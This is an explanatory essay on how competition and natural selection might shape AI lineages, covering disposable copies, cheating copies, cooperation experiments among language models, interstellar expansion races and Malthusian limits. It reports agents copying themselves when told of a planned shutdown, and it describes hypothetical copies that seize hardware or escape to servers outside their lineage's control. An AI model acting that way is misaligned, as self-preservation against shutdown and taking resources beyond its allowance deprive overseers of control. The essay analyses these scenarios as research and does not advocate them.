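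A superorganism's main advantage is that it can delete members freely, whereas copies that cared about their own survival would resist. It could save a worker's state when the worker is most alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The superorganism could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest.

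Competition would turn this advantage into a larger population. Like the agents that rent their own servers, emulations would multiply until they could barely pay for their hardware. A lineage that was even modestly more productive could then outbid the others. A superorganism could also limit its own copying to keep its wages high, and spend the profit on research.

Countries that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind those that allowed them. Shulman adds that a superorganism might accept a war that destroyed 90% of its members, because it could replace them. Superorganisms could use joint teams of trusted copies to police treaties. In the extreme case, this would create a singleton, a world order with a single power at the top.

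Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small units, such as a body or a team, but much less in large ones. Copies assigned to different jobs would adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned. A superorganism that kept using one all-purpose version would do each job worse than a specialist would. Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains a superorganism would. For instance, an emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer cover its costs.

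Hanson's objection weakens the claim that one superorganism would take over everything, but not the claim that lineages of disposable copies would do well. Many AI products already use such short-lived copies. Where no lineage resists shutdown, accepting it gives none of them an advantage. But Pan and colleagues found that some of the agents they tested copied themselves when they learned of a planned shutdown. This could help a single copy leave descendants, but would handicap a lineage that needs to reassign its hardware quickly.

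### Divergence and cheats

A superorganism is vulnerable to members that stop cooperating. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives cancer as the biological example: a mutation makes a cell keep dividing, and its descendants multiply and harm the body. If each copy of an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that made it take hardware for itself, a lineage that made a million copies would have a 63% chance of producing at least one copy with that error.

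Since software can copy weights exactly, cheats are more likely to arise from what copies pick up after they start running, such as memories, edited prompts and fine-tuning. Shulman's solution is to delete every copy after a short time and replace it from a saved file. If a cheat doubled every 12 hours and the lineage replaced all its copies once a day, a single cheat could become at most four before the next replacement.

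Regularly replacing copies with fresh ones from a saved file doesn't stop cheats if they can alter that file or the notes that copies leave for their successors. It also discards what the copies have learned, unless the lineage can merge it into the saved version. Merging models, as in Gilestro's experiments, might recover part of it. A lineage that lets its copies live longer gets more specialised workers but gives cheats more time to spread.

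A cheating copy might escape altogether by moving to servers its lineage does not control, where nobody would replace it. It would resemble the cancers that Rainey (2026) describes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which spread from animal to animal in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish and have become lineages of their own.

### Selection within groups and between them

Competition between groups can keep cheats from taking over. Rainey reports an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red cells and faster-growing green cells. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, green cells had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both colours persisted.

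*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict among five commercial language models. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, everyone risked losing their remaining units. A player who contributed less than the others always had a higher expected payoff than they did, whether or not the group reached 120. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its fair share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, which often made the group fall short.

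The researchers used the payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy those that earned more. In a population of six agents, Qwen was the most successful. At a 90% risk of loss, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, did best when the risk was 50% or 90%. A Qwen agent still earned more than the others in its group, but it also competed with agents in other groups, whose results it had not harmed. The result did not hold when selection was weak. Huynh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which prompts became uncooperative under selection between individuals but stayed cooperative under selection between groups.

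A firm is a group in this sense, because its bankruptcy can remove all its AI systems at once. Competition between firms could therefore favour systems that work well together, but only if firms fail often enough relative to how fast cheats spread inside them. New models would also have to inherit the cooperative tendency. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. No one has yet tested whether these tendencies persist from one generation of a company's models to the next.

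### Tapes Together Strong

Destructive behaviour can also decline without kinship or reputation. In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha and colleagues started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. In every round, each program received 24 units of energy, and the simulation joined programs in pairs that could read and overwrite each other's code. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction. Programs reproduced by writing their own code over their partner's, which an efficient program could do with 11 bytes. They could also steal energy, but lost a fifth of what they took.

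Programs that copied themselves evolved from random bytes and rarely stole, even though they met random partners and had no memory of earlier meetings. Mutations that broke the thieves' code only partly explain this, because thieves also stayed below 20% of the population in a test without mutation. In another test, which varied the amount stolen and the share lost, thieves averaged between 8% and 31% of the population, depending on the amount stolen.

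Part of the explanation is that theft can use up the energy that the thief needs to reproduce. In a simplified model, a pair runs out before the thief has finished copying itself if

$$2\varepsilon < L\,(1 + (1-\alpha)\,\delta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the energy each program receives, $L$ is the number of bytes to copy, $\delta$ is the amount stolen with each byte copied, and $\alpha$ is the fraction that the thief keeps. With $\varepsilon = 24$, $L = 11$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, this happens when $\delta$ is above about 17. Theft did become rarer in the test without mutation when $\delta$ rose from 16 to 32. But in the test with varied amounts, thieves were about as common at 64 as at 16, so starvation cannot be the whole explanation.

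The order of events also mattered. In a simpler simulation, pairs of agents first cooperated or defected, then the one with more energy was more likely to replace the other, and defectors took over. Cooperators took over when reproduction depended on the energy agents had before interacting. They also took over when the order could evolve, as long as mutual defection did not increase the total energy.

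In a further experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by solving sums, and received it for free only when their reserves were low. Each could solve a sum alone or a joint sum that used its partner's number. If both solved the joint sum, each earned 6 shares of energy, and if both worked alone, each earned 5. If only one solved the joint sum, it earned 2 and its partner earned 7. Programs came to choose the joint sum more often than the solo one. Stealing rose for a while, then declined. Programs solved more sums when they received less free energy.

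These results depended on several conditions. Theft wasted energy, and programs could overwrite a thief while it was running. When some places received much more energy than others, programs did well only if they interacted with their neighbours rather than with random partners. In one variant, where the program with the most energy always ran first, stealing spread through a large part of the population. The "cooperative" programs still reproduced by erasing their partners.

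The result therefore probably would not carry over to a market of AI agents. An agent that pays for copies with what it has just earned can spend what it steals directly on more copies, as in the version of the simpler simulation where defectors won. Most agents also cannot rewrite a thief's code.

### Whether cooperation would extend to people

Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. He thinks these systems may well cooperate with one another, but doubts that this would help people. An AI system has a reason to return favours only while people have something to offer it, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. Kin selection favours helping relatives, so it would not lead AI systems to help people, who are more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Competition between groups would favour including people only if groups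 of people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Such competition could also make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop and attack others.

The argument about kinship is convincing. With $r$ between AI systems and people close to zero, Hamilton's rule does not favour costly help for people, while close relatedness could help copies act together against them. The argument about favours depends more on who controls the resources. Unlike ravens, people own power stations, chip factories and bank accounts, and while they control these, even a much more capable AI system could gain by dealing honestly with people. People can also favour helpful systems as long as they decide which ones to copy.

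### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Humans and AI systems might instead become parts of the same competitor. Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that growing dependence could turn humans and AI into "an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level". They compare this to the origin of complex cells, in which two kinds of microbe merged. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

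In addition to dependence, human-AI pairs would have to meet Lewontin's conditions, so children would have to inherit both halves of the pair. Rainey's example is a law that requires every child to receive a device containing a copy of a parent's AI system. The AI does not have to be in human DNA, as long as something ensures that it passes from parent to child with what it has learned from the parent. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

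If all children used the same model from the same company, there would be little variation for selection to act on. Selection on families would also be slow, because a human generation takes about 25 years. Companies replace their models far more often, so competition among models would probably change the AI half of the pair much faster than selection on families would.

Firms could change more quickly than families. Rainey points out that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. But if an AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new site, where it would recruit people and run a similar business. Competition would then favour the combinations of AI and business that produced the most successors, and the firms might select and train people to follow the AI's decisions.

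Rainey warns that humans, despite having created AI, could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria did. Mitochondria descend from one of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, but they have lost most of their genes and now depend on the nucleus.

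## Selection at the edge of an expanding population

Lineages that spread between the stars would have far more room to compete on speed than cane toads had in Australia. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) derives mathematically what that competition would favour. Hanson wrote it partly to ask whether aliens could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving anything we would notice, but its mathematics applies to colonists of any kind, including AI lineages that meet its assumptions.

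### What the model assumes

A colony grows at a star or another resource-rich place, then launches seeds, probes that can start new colonies from local material. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each system goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists' goals differ or change over the generations, and each colony is free to act as it likes. The expansion has gone on for so long that only the fastest sustainable strategies remain at the leading edge.

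Further assumptions keep the mathematics manageable: that technology has stopped improving, that all systems are alike and evenly spread, and that seeds fly past many systems before they land.

### From growth to speed

Suppose a colony grows for $s$ years and then launches its seeds. By then it has resources $R$, and each seed costs $C$, so it can launch $R/C$ of them. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy some on the way. Let $A$ be the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive a flight of distance $x$. Each colony then founds

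$$G = \frac{R}{CA}$$

new colonies, which Hanson calls generational growth. If seeds fly at speed $v$, a generation takes

$$T = s + \frac{x}{v}$$

and the lineage advances at an average speed of $x/T$.

Now suppose that $G = 2$ at the very front, so each colony founds two more. The colonists could launch a little earlier, with fewer resources, or aim a little farther and lose more seeds. Either change would lower $G$ and raise $x/T$. As long as $G$ stayed above 1, a lineage that made the change would survive and pull ahead, and the old front would no longer be the front. This can go on until there is no growth left to trade for speed. Colonists at a stable front therefore behave as though they were solving

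$$\max \frac{x}{T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G = 1$$

On average, then, exactly one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, no matter how many it launches. Selection at the front favours the lineage whose descendants are farthest out, whereas elsewhere it favours the lineage that leaves the most descendants. This is because a slower lineage's seeds reach systems that are already occupied, however many seeds it has.

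In the model, hardy seeds are also worth building even if each takes far more resources. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it replaces $A$ with its square root. A colony that had to launch a trillion plain seeds for one to survive would need only a million of the hardier kind, so it could use up to a million times as many resources on each. Halving the risk again would reduce the number needed to a thousand.

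Very few colonists would stay behind, because a colony turns nearly all its capital into seeds at launch and anyone left over wants to follow as soon as possible. Colonists who fall behind the front find more systems occupied, so they stay longer at each stop and settle for poorer sites, but they are still trying to catch up. They have no use for projects that take a long time to yield returns, such as collecting most of a star's light or mining the star itself, so Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the tree trunks.

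So selection at the front would favor AI systems that seek whatever resources support the fastest growth, which are not necessarily the largest stores of matter and energy. For example, a fast-growing lineage might gain more from an asteroid than from the Sun.

### An illustration

The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how strong the selection might be. A colony starts with one unit of resources and grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. A seed costs 1,000 units. Seeds fly 100 light years at half the speed of light, and $A = e^{0.01x}$, so about 2.7 seeds must leave for one to arrive. Setting $G = 1$ gives

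$$e^{0.1s} = 1000 \times e^{1}, \qquad s = 10\,(\ln 1000 + 1) \approx 79 \text{ years}$$

The flight takes another 200 years. The wave therefore covers 100 light years every 279 years, or 0.358 of the speed of light.

A second lineage uses half its resources in every generation for something other than expansion, such as proving theorems. It has to grow twice as large before it can produce the same number of seeds.

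| | Spends everything on seeds | Spends half on other ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before launch | 79 years | 86 years |
| Flight | 200 years | 200 years |
| Speed of the wave, as a share of light speed | 0.358 | 0.350 |
| Distance behind after 10,000 years | – | 87 light years |

After about 36 generations, the gap of 87 light years is less than one hop. It still matters, because it keeps widening and the systems just ahead are taken. But it is surprisingly small for a lineage that spends half of its resources on other goals, because a colony that grows exponentially makes up for a halving in seven years, and most of each generation is spent in flight. A lineage that spent only 1% on other goals would fall little more than one light year behind in 10,000 years.

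The example fixes the hop at 100 light years because, with these numbers, a longer hop is always better. Hops of 1,000 light years would raise the wave's speed to 0.461 of the speed of light. But each colony would have to accumulate 22 million units to launch 22,000 seeds, and real star systems would start to run short of easily used resources. Hanson shows that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the front do not launch until growth at home has begun to slow. If the first AI lineages followed the same rule, they would not leave the solar system in earnest while growth here was still speeding up.

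### When the colonists are AI systems

Hanson (2000), in *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, argued that the edge of a colonisation wave is a stable and "dumb" environment. He was answering a mailing-list question about whether the settlers were really artificial intelligences, or uploaded minds, that reproduced by copying themselves. Adaptability helps when surroundings change often or contain other adapted creatures, but colonists at the front only face varying amounts of dead matter. If seeds are small, selection may therefore remove resource-intensive features such as sexual reproduction and "a memory of human desires". One of Hintze's lineages similarly lost its attention layer.

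A seed would probably have room for a full account of what people want. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, take 30 grams as a reasonable weight for a seed, including its AI and manipulator arms, although their upper limit, based on a cautious design from 1980, is 500 tons. They calculate that one gram of diamond could in principle store about twenty times as much data as the whole human world had at the time, so the account would add almost nothing to the weight. The account is more likely to be lost through decay than through lack of storage, because colonists at the front could lose it without travelling any slower.

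AI systems could prevent decay by copying themselves exactly, but this would undermine the assumption that colonists differ. Differences would then have to come from several lineages leaving the solar system, or from systems redesigning themselves on the way.

Rare copying errors might be enough to change a wave completely, however, if one of the few mutants can outcompete its ancestors. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, apply a version of the standard predator-prey equations to probes whose mutant descendants consume the original type. In their model, the mutants drive the originals extinct and spread through the galaxy in their place.

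AI lineages could also inherit traits in a way that the 1998 model leaves out. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a later, non-mathematical version, mentions that descendants might arrive as signals after a seed has landed. Signals travel at the speed of light, so they would overtake the wave in the illustration. A message sent from 1,000 light years behind the front would catch up in about 1,560 years. If colonies at the front installed designs or goals received this way, their traits would no longer depend only on which ancestors had travelled fastest.

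### Expanding first and consuming later

Carl Shulman, who also made the argument about superorganisms, replied to Hanson in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One cares only about expanding as fast as possible, and the other wants to fill the universe with rich and happy lives. Unlike the lineage that spends half its resources on other ends, the second civilisation can delay spending on its other goals. It can expand just as fast as its rival until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can, and only then turn to what it cares about.

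Until then, its only extra burden is the instruction to change course at the end. Shulman suggests that carrying it might slow the seeds by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Chance differences in dust and the spacing of stars would matter far more. Even this small disadvantage would eventually be decisive if unclaimed resources extended forever, but the expansion of the universe puts everything more than some billions of light years away out of reach.

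Shulman accepts that colonists would race to expand but denies that the race selects for those who value only expansion. A lineage that consumes half its resources at every stop is selected against at the front because it is slower. But a lineage with other values avoids this disadvantage if it behaves exactly like a pure expander until the race is over. Pure expanders therefore gain almost no advantage from valuing only expansion.

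But the patient lineage has to keep its instruction intact. Because the instruction has no effect until the end of the journey, it is useless along the way, like the short story that shrank in one of Hintze's lineages. Suppose that one colony in a thousand loses the instruction in each generation and never recovers it. After 36 generations, 96% of colonies would still have it. After 1,000 generations, the number needed to cross the galaxy in hops of 100 light years, only 37% would. Shulman answers that computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so the real rate of loss could be many orders of magnitude lower. That seems right for stored text, but it is less reassuring if colonies redesign themselves, since a redesign can change what a system does with a perfectly preserved instruction.

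A lineage that puts off consumption must also be able to keep the resources it has claimed. Hanson assumes that defenders would have the advantage, because interstellar travel takes so many resources that conquering even a moderately developed system would use more than it gained. Sandberg makes a similar assumption because defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a net loss. If both are wrong, colonists would have to devote much of their resources to weapons, and a lineage that waited until it was safe to consume might never do so.

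Hanson's 2008 version already allowed for some of this. A lineage can remain competitive at the front while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources at systems far behind, because selection opposes this "only weakly". If even a few colonists stayed put, they could soon resettle the region the wave had passed through and hold it against later arrivals. Their behavior there would depend on inclinations that had faced little selection during the race. The 1998 paper's burnt-out region, with a few stragglers hurrying to leave, is the result if nobody chooses to stay behind.

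### Very long flights and few generations

Natural selection requires generations, and the number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel in one voyage. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light years without stopping, so the fastest way to cover long distances is to stop often.

In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg describe a plan for spreading between galaxies with hardly any stops. A civilisation launches probes from the solar system directly at every galaxy it can reach, and each probe that arrives builds more probes and sends them to the stars of its new galaxy. They calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would supply the energy for the launches from the solar system. According to a summary of the paper (*what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*), probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed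 of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it.

Under this plan, a colony at almost any star in the reachable universe would be only two launches away from Earth. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) contrasts this with Hanson's scenario. Short hops give evolutionary pressure many generations to act on settlers, while long-range launches give it few. Sandberg rejects the assumption of a long succession of colonies, each slightly faster than the last.

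Competition is just as severe when the expansion lasts only a few generations. In the illustration, the lineage that spends half its resources on other goals loses seven years per generation, so it would be 14 years late after two generations. If the first lineage to reach a system keeps it, a 14-year delay is enough to lose every system that both lineages aimed at. But evolution has little time to produce lineages that are better at expanding, so the lineage best placed at the start wins.

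Long flights are harder inside a galaxy than between galaxies. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg says dust may be up to a few million times denser inside galaxies, which would limit an unshielded fast probe to about 1,000 parsecs, or 3,300 light years. Crossing the Milky Way would then take around 30 hops. Sandberg thinks good shielding would extend the range, and that probes could avoid much of the dust by flying above the galactic plane. But he calls the analysis of shielding informal, and he had not published it at the time.

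Thirty generations may be enough for probes to evolve faster spreading. Bean beetles did so within ten generations in Ochocki and Miller's experiment, but they started with plenty of heritable variation, and exactly copied probes might have none.

Stops between galaxies would add few generations. Sandberg reports a calculation for probes that start at half the speed of light and gradually slow down relative to the galaxies around them as the universe expands. They can travel 1.24 billion parsecs on a single launch, or 2.31 billion if they stop every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again. The stops nearly double the distance, but a lineage would make only a handful of them on a journey of several billion years.

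Probes could go through many more generations if they gathered material and reproduced in flight. But they would have to accelerate everything they collected to their own speed, which takes a great deal of energy for a fast probe.

### Races between settlers

Sandberg also asks what happens if two groups with equally advanced technology leave from the same place at the same time. In the simplest case, the richer group wins everything. It aims probes of the same mass at the same targets as its rival, and uses its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few desirable targets and send faster probes there. If the richer group found out, it could do the same and still win, so secrecy would be valuable.

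A group can also overtake a rival by collecting resources nearby before setting out on a long journey. Sandberg gives the example of a race to a star 200 light years away. Group 1 launches immediately at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after about 240 years. Group 2 has fewer resources and can reach only 0.55 of light speed, so it would need 361 years. But if it first spends some years claiming nearby systems and pools their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. It would lose the race if it gathered for less than seven years, which would yield too few resources, or for more than 40, which would give Group 1 too long a head start. Sandberg calls Group 1's choice a major strategic mistake because it could have claimed the nearby systems itself.

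The tactic depends on how quickly newcomers can put a star system to use. Armstrong and Sandberg earlier estimated that this takes about 40 years, a delay that would defeat the tactic over 200 light years but hardly matter over two million. So in long races, the group that acquires the most resources near home has an advantage over the one that leaves first.

Waiting can be worthwhile even when it brings no new territory. On a journey of a billion light years, a group should wait a year if that will let it travel faster by one billionth of the speed of light. Sensible groups might therefore wait until their technology stopped improving. The richer group would then be sure to win, so the poorer one would be tempted to leave early and in secret.

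Extra resources stop helping once probes reach the highest speed they can survive. Dust grains hit a faster probe with more energy, and even thin interstellar gas acts on it like a beam of protons. Sandberg considers an absurdly high limit, where a probe's kinetic energy is 100 million times the energy contained in its mass. To reach it, settlers would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the one needed for 87% of light speed, and the solar system alone could supply the energy for that lower speed. He concludes that powering the expansion would use a very small share of the resources the settlers could reach.

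### How much a race would burn

Slow expansion takes very little energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which one square kilometre of solar collectors in space near Earth could gather within hours. There are about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so one probe a year would cover them all in 10,000 years.

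It is less clear whether a race would be wasteful. Hanson does not estimate what fraction of all resources the colonists would use up, either in the 1998 paper, despite its title, or in the 2008 version.

The question came up again in an exchange that began with Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026), a criticism of *The strategy-stealing assumption*. That essay describes a world in which people control 99% of the resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. If people can copy any strategy the AI systems might use, they can hope to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Shulman's reply to Hanson relies on a similar idea, since the patient civilisation copies the strategy of the pure expanders.

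Wei Dai argues that copying fails when the contestants can destroy what they are competing for. In one of his examples, player A can take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both sides lose everything. If A passes, player B gets the same choice. A would be fairly content if B won, but B cares only about winning and will take the gamble, so A does best to surrender immediately. A lineage that cared about the fate of the universe could be at the same disadvantage against one that cared only about its own share.

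Wei Dai cited Hanson's paper as a reason to think that settling space is this kind of destructive contest. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this, though he said he had not looked into it seriously. He thought the parties would probably negotiate, and that even without negotiation they would burn only a small fraction of their resources, because a very small fraction would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed. Wei Dai replied that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light, so rivals trying to outrun each other would have to put almost all their resources into propulsion.

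The kinetic energy of a probe of mass $m$ at speed $v$ is

$$E = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The table compares it with the energy contained in the probe's own mass, $mc^2$.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Kinetic energy, in multiples of $mc^2$ | Years to travel 100,000 light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 |
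| 0.5 | 0.15 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,111 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,010 |
| 0.999 | 21 | 100,100 |

Wei Dai is right about the middle column, but the last one supports Greenblatt. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 of the speed of light takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens a journey of 101,000 years by about 900. Going on to 0.9999 would save only 90 more. Another participant objected along these lines, and Wei Dai agreed that the energy argument was not conclusive. The extra energy still has some value, since arriving a year early is enough to win an unclaimed system. But a small detour, or one collision with a dust grain, could outweigh what a probe had gained from it.

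Stopping a probe may take more resources than launching it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe using a fusion rocket to brake a 30-gram seed must have a launch mass of 20 kilograms if it travels at half the speed of light, 13.6 tonnes at 80%, and 1.3 billion tonnes at 99%. An antimatter rocket could brake from 99% with a launch mass of 3.2 kilograms, and a magnetic sail that pushes against interstellar gas might need even less fuel. The most practical speed therefore depends heavily on which braking method turns out to work.

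Wei Dai then suggested that rivals could send more ships instead of faster ones. In his toy model, two players each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one. If A spends $a$ and B spends $b$, A ends up with

$$0.5 - a + \frac{a}{a + b}$$

galaxies. Each player does best by spending 0.25, which is half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without a contest, they would have had 1 each.

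The proportion wasted falls as the prize grows. If the same two players competed for 100 galaxies, they would each use up everything they had, but their combined loss would be only one galaxy out of 101. Waste becomes serious if expansion proceeds in many small stages and the players use what they win in each stage to fight over the next. If each stage instead doubled the radius of the settled region, the players would win seven eighths of the final volume in the last stage, with no later stage in which to use it up.

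The toy model also assumes that a player's share of the prize is proportional to the resources it uses. Greenblatt in effect denies this, since he expects extra resources to make little difference after a small initial amount. Sandberg suggests the assumption could hold once both sides' probes fly at the limiting speed. Each further probe is then another chance of arriving first, and rivals could rationally use up any amount of resources on probes. The dispute therefore depends on both the physics of high speed and whether a hundredth probe sent to the same star would noticeably improve the odds of getting there first.

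### What the objections leave standing

The mathematics still holds despite these objections. If AI lineages have to make many short hops, differ in ways that their successors inherit, and recognise only arrival as a claim to an empty star system, the front will still come to consist of lineages that move at nearly the fastest sustainable speed. Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

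The model is less reliable for predicting what AI systems would value or what most of the settled universe would look like. Shulman's example of a patient civilisation shows that very different aims can lead to the same behaviour at the front, and most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the front. The enormous waste that the paper's title suggests depends on further assumptions about speed, numbers and hop length that the paper does not test.

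If the flights are long and the generations few, most selection between lineages has to happen before departure. The advantage then goes to the lineages that have accumulated the most energy and material around the Sun, so selection favors traits that help a lineage grow in the solar system. Sandberg warns that great waste is still possible, because settlers far enough apart can no longer enforce any agreement, and those who use resources early may lose most of the resources' potential value. Any rules would have to be in place before the settlers lost contact.

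The number of generations depends partly on interstellar dust, which astronomers can study now. Small grains are fairly well known, but the larger ones that could destroy a probe are hard to observe. Sandberg, in the interview with Muehlhauser, ranked a better understanding of these larger grains as the most useful next step in this research. If they are common and shields do not work, seeds will have to make short hops, and the selection Hanson describes will have hundreds of generations to act. But a few launches could settle the galaxy before selection had changed the settlers much if large grains are rare.

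## Whether selection continues in the long run, and what could stop it

Competition for empty territory ends once all of it is settled. AI systems in the settled regions could run short of energy and hardware long before that, because a population that copies itself easily can outgrow any supply.

### Growth against a limited supply

The economist Thomas Malthus argued two centuries ago that when workers earn more, more of their children survive, and competition for work drives wages back down. But incomes have risen since then, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives two reasons: most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and human children take about fifteen years to mature.

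Neither check on population growth is reliable for software. Bostrom thinks a population of AI systems or emulations could double within days, because a copy is ready to work as soon as it starts. Even if many had no interest in copying themselves, those that did would soon be the majority. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until few systems could afford another copy, as with the agents that rent their own servers.

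Settling space would delay this but not prevent it. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they have reached after $t$ years grows as $t^3$, so its yearly growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

The volume's growth rate is 1% a year after 300 years and 0.03% after 10,000. Between years 10,000 and 11,000, the volume grows only 1.33-fold. A population growing continuously at 1% a year would grow about 22,000-fold in that time, leaving each system with about 1/16,500 of what it had before.

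Better technology only delays the end of growth. If systems learned to do a million times as much with each unit of energy, that would offset about 1,400 years of growth at 1% a year. Assadi argues more generally in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that income per head must stop growing if a fixed stock of resources can yield only a limited amount of wealth. The modern era may then be a brief gap between two Malthusian periods.

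### Whether AI systems would keep multiplying

The arithmetic shows that growth has to stop, but not necessarily at subsistence. AI systems with spare resources could limit their numbers, or enlarge themselves instead of making copies.

Whether enlargement pays depends on economies of scale. Suppose a system with resources $s$ earns $s^q$. If it splits into two systems with half the resources each, together they earn

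$$2\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^q = 2^{1-q}\,s^q$$

With $q = 0.9$, splitting raises earnings by 7%, and with $q = 1.1$ it lowers them by 7%. Selection would therefore favour many small systems in the first case and a few large ones in the second. Distance limits how large a system can usefully become. Hanson thinks future minds could be far larger or smaller than ours, but expects them to keep some local beliefs and plans because communicating over short distances takes far fewer resources.

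Limiting numbers is harder to sustain. A lineage that stopped at half the number of systems its energy could support would have twice as much energy for each one, but only if others could not use the rest to multiply. Hamon and colleagues' foragers did evolve to leave food uneaten, but their offspring inherited the patch.

Even a crowded population may evolve very little. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, points out that once resources run out, new systems can start only when old ones die and free up resources. He imagines tiny self-replicating diamond machines that eat the whole Earth and are so durable that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun dies.

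Selection takes less time when systems are replaced more often. A lineage whose share grows by 1% per generation relative to its rivals takes about 920 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. That is 9,200 years if whatever runs on a typical piece of hardware is replaced every ten years, and 920 million years if it is replaced every million years. Today's AI systems are much closer to the ten-year case, because their owners replace models often and chips wear out.

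Assadi suggests that selection could become more effective once technology stops improving. Today, a practice that suits one level of technology is often obsolete before it has spread widely. If technology stayed the same for thousands of years, small advantages would have time to accumulate. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning that most of what people do is a by-product of inherited tendencies and doesn't help them leave descendants. Tomasik leaves open whether this will last.

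### What competition could eliminate

If selection does continue, it could remove things that people value. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen, without claiming that either is likely.

In one scenario, emulations hire specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking, including doing their accounts, putting their thoughts into words and running their personal lives. More efficient rivals displace the emulations that prefer to do these things themselves. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society that contains no conscious beings. In the other scenario, everyone is still conscious but works without a break at dull tasks, because play, art and friendship no longer help anyone to leave copies.

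Assadi gives farming as a historical precedent. Farming feeds more people from the same land than foraging does, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move, take up farming or die. Farming spread even though early farmers were worse fed and had more disease than foragers, and nobody chose this outcome for humanity as a whole.

Bostrom's scenarios assume that the things people value use more resources than they bring in. Art and humour might bring in enough by serving as signals of ability, much as a peacock's tail signals health because only a healthy bird can grow one. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough to preserve them. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which software may not need, and an auditor could inspect a system's abilities with fewer resources than the system would use to display them. Some signals are also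 worthless in themselves. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for instance, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

Assadi mentions that digital minds could evolve to take more joy in their endless work, but could also evolve to be more afraid of doing it badly. If joy and fear raised output equally, selection would not favour either, so the designers could choose between them.

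Unselfish values may also survive better than hobbies. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Shulman's patient civilisation, which expands first and pursues its other goals later, is an example. Tomasik agrees that far-sighted altruists could remain competitive but expects them to be a minority. Companies and armies also plan ahead, and an egoist who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient.

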